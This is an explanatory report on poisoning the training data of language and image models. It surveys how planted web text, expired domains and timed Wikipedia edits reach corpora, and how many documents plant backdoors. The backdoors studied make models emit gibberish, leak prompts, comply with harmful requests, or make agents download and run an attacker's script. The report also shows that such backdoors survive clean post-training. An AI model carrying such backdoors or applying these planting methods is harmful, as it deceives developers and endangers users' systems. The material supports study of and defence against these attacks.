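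These labels record what the text says, so they can't be wrong in the way a caption can be wrong about a picture. If a web page states that a lender never charges late fees, the correct next token after "never charges late" is "fees", even if the lender charges them every month. The developer can't replace that label with a more accurate one without rewriting the page. An inspector could check the claim instead, but a false claim doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary web text contains a lot of fiction, mistakes and quotations from people who are wrong, and developers train models on much of it.

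Carlini's attack on guessed labels does not apply directly to pretraining, because a language model doesn't guess its own labels during pretraining. The image experiments also used models that are small by today's standards. But in both pretraining and Carlini's attack, an outsider can control what the model trains on without access to anything a trusted person has labelled. Carlini made this connection in 2021, citing earlier work in which researchers poisoned language models through text scraped from the internet. He expected other forms of training without human labels to be similarly vulnerable.

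| | Corrupted labels | Corrupted unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | Has to gain influence over the labelling, for example as a contractor or a supplier of labelled data | Has to publish material that the developer will collect; some attacks also require knowledge of the model or its labelled data |
| Volume to inspect | The labelled set, which may be as small as 40 images in semi-supervised learning | Everything the developer collects, from tens of thousands of images to trillions of tokens |
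| What an inspector sees | An input and a label that don't match | An odd blend, an image with a faint pattern, or text that may look ordinary; often no separate label to check |
| What trusted labels can still correct | The wrong labels themselves, if a trusted person relabels the data | Behaviour on the inputs that trusted people label, and sometimes on similar ones |

How much the last row helps depends on the attack. In Carlini's attack, the wrong label can't spread if a trusted person correctly labels the target and the images next to it. In the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the images with the grid already have the right label, so the developer would need something else, such as correctly labeled images from other classes with the same grid. The developer would have to know about the grid to make those.

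Developers usually train language models on trusted labels in post-training, after the models have learned from web text. Trusted demonstrations can teach a model to describe a lender's fees accurately when a user asks about them. But they give no direct evidence about how the model responds to a trigger phrase that appears in none of the prompts, so the developer has to hope that the correction carries over to prompts that contain it. The attack still requires a developer to collect the attacker's text for training, which publishing it on a web page doesn't guarantee.

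## How attackers can get text into web-scale training sets

Between publication and training, a web page goes through a series of automated steps, any of which can remove it. Developers built these steps mainly to save storage and improve quality, but the steps also discard a lot of planted text.

A crawler, a program that follows links and site directories and saves a copy of each page, first has to find the planted page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each hold roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). A planted page won't be collected if no crawler visits it or if the site blocks crawlers. Common Crawl also saves only the HTML that the server sends and doesn't run the page's scripts, so it misses text that a script loads later.

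An extraction program then converts the HTML to plain text and removes menus and other boilerplate, along with any planted text it misclassifies. Deduplication removes repeated documents, so an attacker who publishes the same article on a thousand sites may end up with only one copy in the corpus. Deduplication is less effective against one comment repeated under a thousand different articles if the developer compares only whole documents.

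The developer then filters the pages. Simple rules reject pages that are very short or repetitive, contain too many symbols, or come from a blocked address. A language classifier rejects pages in unwanted languages, and a quality classifier scores the rest, often by how closely they resemble encyclopedia articles or educational text. Gibberish is likely to fail these tests, but a fluent false claim may pass them all because none of them checks facts.

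Finally, the developer decides how much text to take from each source. A page that passed every filter may still go unused if the developer samples only part of its source, while a page from a favoured source may appear several times. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, and Wikipedia only 0.067%.

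### Web addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with a caption for each. Developers who want to train on one download the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer published the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker can exploit this delay. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put new images at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the developer downloads a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

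"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But on the day COYO-700M came out in 2022, domains that together cost less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images, because its maintainers had taken almost a year to collect the addresses and some domains had lapsed in that time.

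The attack can only affect people who download a dataset after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests sent to them, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The new owner of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which stays in the maintainer's list. An attacker can get around this by buying domains that host images whose captions already name the class they want. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers took 1,000 images whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten words and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. For six of the ten, the model gave the picture the attacker's label, although each attack altered only 0.00025%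 of the dataset. In a second test, they tried to make a filter for sexual content block ten harmless pictures, and it blocked nine. Neither attack changed the captions, so securing the labels would not have stopped them.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had poisoned a dataset this way. In the CC3M dataset, they found only one domain that had changed both owner and images, and its new owner was serving advertisements. A search of several thousand domains in LAION-400M also found nothing malicious.

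The researchers proposed a defence that uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match its hash. The maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B adopted the proposal. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program.

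Hashes also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who requires matching hashes therefore loses about two-thirds of the dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes at all. Hashes also don't help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it.

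### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots of the site. If a snapshot captures a false edit before a volunteer removes it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call an attack timed this way frontrunning. At the time of their study, the English edition produced snapshots twice a month.

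The Wikipedia snapshot program went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach most of them to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From the snapshot timing and the reversion delays, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. Their estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

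The researchers calculated these figures from past records and made no edits themselves. They expect limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts to keep a real attacker well below such shares. But few attackers would need to alter 6.5% of an encyclopedia, and an attacker targeting a single article could try several times.

Wikipedia could make it harder to time a malicious edit by copying articles into each snapshot in random order. It could also hold each snapshot for a period and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would keep out a false statement that looks reasonable to editors.

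A poisoned snapshot matters more when it makes up a larger share of the training data. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but it is a tiny part of Dolma 3. Most training text now comes from ordinary websites, where these defences don't apply. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with, and no editors to review changes. However, an attacker can't know which of those pages a developer will use.

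### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who deals with this uncertainty by posting in many places. Many websites let visitors add comments, so an attacker can put text on established pages without owning them. The method resembles a propaganda campaign run through automated accounts, except that the posts are aimed at crawlers instead of people.

To estimate how much of this text would reach a training set, the researchers developed a method called HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

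P(included) = P(page can take the text) × P(crawling and extraction keep it) × P(filters keep it)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step. The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for comment systems. They took saved copies of the pages with comment systems, replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering tools used for Dolma 3. The last column of the table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

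| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Deduplication removed nothing further. The overall probability is about 0.13%, and Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to reach that total, but 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Inserting that many would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

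This estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances. The 3.4% covers every page with a comment system, including those that require an account. In a separate count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they survived filtering equally well, the probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. The researchers also replaced comments that websites had already published, so their figures don't account for spam filters or moderators. They did post comments to test websites on their own computers, and those comments survived extraction, but the websites used default settings that allowed anonymous comments.

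Whether a comment passes Dolma 3's filters seems to depend more on the page than on the comment. Existing comments passed 7.2% of the time and planted ones 5.5%, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters evaluate whole documents, so the article above a short comment mostly determines the result. A developer could change this by removing comments or filtering them separately.

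Advertisements turned out to be useless to attackers, although anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because a script fills them after the page loads. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements were in separate frames whose text the crawler couldn't read. None of the advertising text it could read came from an advertiser.

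Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test of this step, about 65% of planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived, compared with only about 1% of gibberish strings. Text meant to make a model answer harmful requests kept its harmful content in 70% of cases, but kept its trigger phrase in only 6.7%. Rewriting is therefore much better at removing unusual triggers than ordinary-sounding opinions.

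Text that reaches the corpus still has to affect the model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short exchanges that favoured one side of a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring Boeing than to the same statement with the names swapped. On average over three pairs, the largest model gave the attacker's side the higher probability 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. After further training on clean demonstrations, both poisoned figures fell to about 54%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. The effect was more persistent in smaller models. Planted text would be harder to filter without "user" and "assistant" labels or similar markers, but text without them had no effect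 on the largest model after the clean training.

Even 0.001% of the largest model's training data is roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering test, since the model trained on about 52 billion tokens and that share is about 520,000. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages. The figure of 250 documents comes from a different attack, which used much longer texts to make a model output gibberish in response to a trigger. Shifting a model's opinion of two companies with short comments may take far more documents.

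### Attempts on the open web

A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page may have found the page through a live search, which is not data poisoning. To show that the model learned the claim in training, someone would need to get the model to repeat it with search switched off, and preferably show that a similar model trained without the planted text doesn't. Most public evidence about attempts to poison training data through the open web doesn't meet this standard.

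The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers described this purpose only as a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

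In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in 33% of answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy and the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) both described the claims as part of the chatbots' training data. But the NewsGuard passage that Meduza quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the claims through live search.

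*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes both the figure and the explanation. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, on topics that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found little else. According to the online journal Riddle Russia, a separate study by the research group ISD also found such gaps.

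This explains the links well, but it doesn't rule out an effect on training. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions, but poisoned training data could just as well affect only the narrow topics where the network supplied most of the text. A propagandist could also look for topics with little other coverage and fill them with text. All four chatbots could search the web, so their answers don't show whether a model had learned something in training or had just found it online.

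DFRLab came closer to testing training itself. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. To test whether archived propaganda reaches a model, it gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model produced the rest. It couldn't test Pravda this way because the network published most of its articles after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

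They did get a result with an older article, a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine that the Russian state broadcaster RT published in January 2023. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced the article almost word for word, which is strong evidence that it trained on the text, either from Common Crawl or from a copy elsewhere. The reproduction doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would repeat the claim to someone who asked about the laboratories.

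A page's presence in the archive did not guarantee that the model could reproduce it. Common Crawl held almost 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Several sites in a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge used scripts to load their articles, so the archived copies DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the same network were in plain HTML, and the model could complete some of those.

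Artists and website owners poison data to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. Nightshade, a tool for artists, adds faint noise to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong artistic style. Website owners can also set traps that lead crawlers through endless pages of generated text, mainly to waste their time. The Russian news portal Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?") describes both methods and concludes that nobody can prove they have a wide effect. Most large AI companies say little about poisoning, and they clean their data before training. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers run into poisoning attempts, but that doesn't show whether any of the material reached a model.

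In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began urging website owners to feed crawlers text designed to damage AI models. According to Futurism, a source told the technology site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds hidden links to the project's text. By default, it also uses the site's robots.txt file, which lists where crawlers may go, to steer them away from those pages. With that setting, only crawlers that ignore robots.txt collect the text, which must then get past the developer's filters to enter a training set. It is unknown how much of the text has ended up in training sets.

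A Reddit group about poisoning AI, also created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a post retrieved during the search, so the false answer isn't evidence that the posts changed the underlying model.

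## How much poisoned text is needed, and whether later training removes it

Poisoned text helps an attacker only if the model learns from it and post-training doesn't remove what it learned. To test this directly, researchers must train language models from scratch on data they have poisoned. That is expensive, so the evidence comes from a few studies of models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

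### The same 250 documents at every size

The largest of these studies, by Souly and colleagues, was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and ran every combination three times.

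Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short tag) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the tag appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. At that stage they couldn't have measured a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model without safety training complies with them anyway.

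They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which comes from the same loss that models minimise in pretraining:

perplexity = exp(loss / n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, about as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, once with the trigger at the end of the passage and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse at that level.

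The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, and failed at every size with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

Anthropic's charts show when the models learned the backdoor. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb about a quarter of the way through training at all four model sizes, after roughly 125 of them. With 250, the model with 2 billion parameters changed first, after about 110 documents, and the smallest model changed last, after about 190. The smallest model also ended with the weakest backdoor, with perplexity rising by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. The number of documents needed was therefore only roughly constant across model sizes, and if anything, larger models needed slightly fewer.

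### Changing the share and the order

Training from scratch was too expensive for testing many mixtures of clean and poisoned data, so Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and added a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

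A model trains on examples in batches and updates its parameters once per batch. When a large part of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of updates on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned examples each update includes. This matters little to an attacker who plants pages around the web, because a developer who shuffles the corpus will spread those pages across batches.

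The timing of the poison during pretraining made little difference. The researchers added batches made up entirely of poison after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches, keeping the learning rate (which scales each parameter update) the same. Four batches were enough at all three points, so a model trained on two or four times as much clean text was no harder to poison. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, though, so an attacker needs many more examples when they are concentrated in a few batches than when they are spread out.

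Souly and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted this formula to the results, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

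attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the exact figures are unreliable outside the range they tested.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training setup. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at all three dataset sizes they tested. When they trained on the smallest dataset with a learning rate sixteen times higher, the number needed fell from 90 to 20.

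Anthropic says it is unclear what it would take to plant a more harmful behaviour or to poison a model of the size that companies now deploy. It adds that earlier work found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or ignore safety training than to make them write gibberish. Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, a step that Anthropic considers an attacker's main difficulty. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could always make the page longer.

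### Why the number might stay constant

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poison by more clean data. This could explain why models of different sizes needed a similar number of poisoned documents. It can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor still appeared after a similar number when the researchers kept the model size fixed and trained on half or twice as much text.

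A second explanation, which Souly and colleagues don't give, is that clean text hardly ever contradicts a backdoor with a rare trigger. The pretraining loss is a sum over all the tokens in the corpus, and can be split into two parts:

total loss = loss on text with no trigger + loss on text that follows the trigger

If the trigger appears in no honest document, every training document that contains it is poisoned. Adding another 100 billion tokens of clean text doesn't change the set of documents containing the trigger. Kearns and Li's limit has the same implication when the disputed inputs are very rare.

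The fine-tuning tests also fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but these were mostly harmless instructions. At every dataset size, they included equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, followed by compliant answers, and harmful requests without it, followed by refusals. A larger dataset therefore gave the model no additional evidence against the backdoor.

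If the explanation is right, some kinds of attack should need more than 250 documents. The number of unpoisoned pages about Boeing and Airbus increases as a corpus grows, so an attacker who wants to change a model's answers about the two companies would have to add more poisoned pages too. Souly and colleagues tested only rare triggers, so their results can't confirm this.

Further training on clean text can still weaken a backdoor. After planting the German backdoor in Pythia, the researchers continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly declined. The clean text didn't contain the trigger, but training on it changed parameters that the backdoor also used. In one test the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took far more training than the one before. The rate of decline also depended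 on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they had only three runs and drew no rule from them.

Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to discover. Right after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German when given a phrase that resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly removed these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger lasted much longer. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would then be less likely to set off the backdoor with a similar phrase.

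### What survives demonstrations and preferences

Post-training differs from continued pretraining because its labels show how the model should behave. Souly and colleagues tested a simplified version on their German backdoor, using questions in German with answers in English as a stand-in for training a model to give safe answers to harmful requests. A hundred of these examples brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero on Pythia. The examples did not need to contain the trigger. But the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, and designed the examples to teach the opposite. They say they did not assess whether backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

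Zhang, Rando and colleagues had tested this a year earlier in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models on clean demonstrations of helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Most of the poison was written as conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers assumed that the attacker wouldn't know how the developer would format conversations, so they copied the formats of five other models and avoided the one they would use in post-training.

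| What the attacker wanted | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repetition of the text in the model's prompt, which may be private | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
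| A preference for one product, or a belief in a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's side |

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. It survived post-training when poison made up 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens, but no longer clearly worked at a tenth of that. These figures are close to those of Souly and colleagues, whose attack succeeded with 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) and failed with 100 (about 168,000). The agreement is only rough because the two studies used different documents and measures. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the share of poison or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

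The attack that failed is the most informative about clean labels. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their poison from a public dataset, HH-RLHF, and used the safe responses from the same dataset in post-training. The clean labels therefore trained the model to refuse the same kind of request that the poison had trained it to fulfill. Post-training included no similar demonstrations to stop the model from writing gibberish after a tag. The failed attack still had some effect, because the trigger often made the poisoned models answer harmful requests incoherently. Zhang and colleagues think that their models may have been too weak to learn the whole pattern, and that a more capable model with enough poison might learn it.

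Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a Claude model to show unwanted behaviour after a trigger, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code. The backdoors remained after standard safety training. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering. But Hubinger and colleagues had planted them deliberately, with a large amount of malicious data, after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment shows what happens once a model has a backdoor, but leaves open whether an outsider who only writes web pages could produce one that lasts.

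The biased preferences in the last row of the table need no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the topic. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether California is larger than Texas. After post-training, the poisoned models more often gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative, including on questions worded differently from those in the poison. Graf and colleagues found that their short comments had a weaker lasting effect, and that clean demonstrations almost erased it in the largest model they tried.

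For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, even a small amount of it produced models that could endanger patients. The researchers propose checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. This defence doesn't depend on finding the poison or retraining the model, and it works for claims that the database covers.

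### From poisoned text to an agent's commands

A poisoned agent could do more harm than a chatbot that outputs gibberish, because it could damage the computer it works on. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether text planted in pretraining data could make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Their agent carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The attacker wants it to download a script from a fixed web address and run it. Whoever controls that address can change the script at any time after the model's release.

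The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages. The first stage used about 144,000 demonstrations, and half of the main set were terminal tasks. The second used 9,369 preference comparisons about safety. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, with rewards based on an automatic check of the result.

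The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so an attacker targeting them wouldn't have to plant anything after training.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first contained sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the attacker's command, much like the poison Zhang and colleagues used. The second stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. The table gives results for the prose version after all the clean training. The one-attempt figures are the share of all the agent's answers that contained the command. The 32-attempt figures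 are the share of requests for which at least one of 32 answers contained it.

| Parameters | File path, one attempt | File path, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figures for one attempt better reflect what a single user would face, and the rate is still about half of answers for the largest model with the file-path trigger. The researchers looked for the command in the agent's output. A language model that reviewed a sample judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the file-path trigger would have downloaded and run the script.

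Clean post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, the attack's success rate for 32 attempts with the file-path trigger was only 30.2% after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which the researchers tested it. Clean demonstrations raised the rate to 92.0% by teaching the model to act as an agent. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

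The backdoor was also specific to its trigger. Poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers without the trigger, and unpoisoned models never produced it. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of ordinary benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%, so a developer who looked only at these benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

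The prose documents worked much better than the sample conversations, which achieved only 3.2% in 32 attempts with the file-path trigger in the largest model, and nothing with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that sample conversations teach a habit of responding, which clean conversations in similar situations can overwrite. A document that states a rule teaches something more like a fact, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. This is a hypothesis, but it matters for filtering, since prose has no conversation format for a filter to detect.

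Some of the difference between 10.5% and 92.7% in the table may come from the tasks instead of the triggers. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on routine tasks, such as finding files, and left out requests to download or install something. They tested the file paths on requests to set up software, and one published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a much more natural response to a request to set up software than to a routine task.

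The results also varied a lot between training runs. With the file-path trigger, success rates across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. On average, success rose with model size in every setup, but the three sizes tested were all below 5 billion parameters, which is a narrow range for predicting results in models many times larger.

This attack needed much more poison than the gibberish attack did. At a share of 0.1%, the poison came to about 100 million tokens. In tests with the rare string and the largest model, Hu and colleagues reduced the share to 0.01% and then 0.0005%, and success in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 0.8%, then rose to 1.4%. They ran each of these tests only once and attribute the slight rise to chance. The smallest amount was 2,500 documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than in the 250 documents that reliably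 backdoored all of Souly and colleagues' models. A few hundred documents can apparently teach a model to write nonsense after a tag, but they fall far short of making an agent reliably run a particular command.

### Triggers that never appear in the corpus

All of these attacks put the trigger or a close variant of it in the training data, where a developer who suspected a particular trigger could search for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoning can work without either. Its method is meant to help dataset owners find out whether someone has trained a model on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both random sequences of tokens, and publishes neither. The owner then adds other texts to the dataset that teach the model to give that response to that prompt.

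The method relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is the direction in which training on that text changes the model's parameters. Two different texts can have similar gradients, and training on one then has much the same effect as training on the other. The owner searches for a poisoned text p that makes this similarity as large as possible:

similarity = cos(gradient of the loss on the secret response after the secret prompt, gradient of the loss on p)

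A value of 1 would mean that the two texts change the parameters in exactly the same direction. The approach resembles that of Shafahi and colleagues, who altered photos so that a dog shared the features of a fish, but it matches training effects instead of features.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, that would happen by chance about once in 2,500 attempts. In the largest model, it happened so often that the probability of coincidence was about 1 in 10^55, so the model had almost certainly learned something about the secret. However, an attacker would want the model to produce the response outright, which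 is a stricter standard than this test.

This poison is also far from practical. An attacker has to know the target's architecture and tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) and train a similar model to compute the gradients. The resulting texts look like jumbled words. A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, and a perplexity check would also have caught them. Some words from the secret appear in a published example, although the full sequence doesn't. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the secret survives post-training.

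The more immediate difficulty for a developer is that models generalise from the triggers they have seen. Hu and colleagues tested their file-path backdoor with paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. After training on demonstrations, the largest model produced the command for 92.0% of requests in 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% for paths that were in the poisoned documents. Blocking the exact paths found in a poisoned document would therefore not have stopped the backdoor from working.

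### Why clean labels miss an absent trigger

A model with a backdoor and a model without one can give the same answer to every prompt in a developer's post-training data if the trigger appears in none of the prompts. When they do, they have the same loss on the demonstrations, so training on these does not favour the clean model. Adding more demonstrations without the trigger doesn't help, and neither does using a more careful labeller, because the labels are already correct.

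Reinforcement learning judges outputs that the model itself produces, so it can penalise the attacker's command only if the model produces it during training. A backdoored agent does that only when it sees the trigger, which the training tasks may not contain. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agent's backdoor survived reinforcement learning almost intact.

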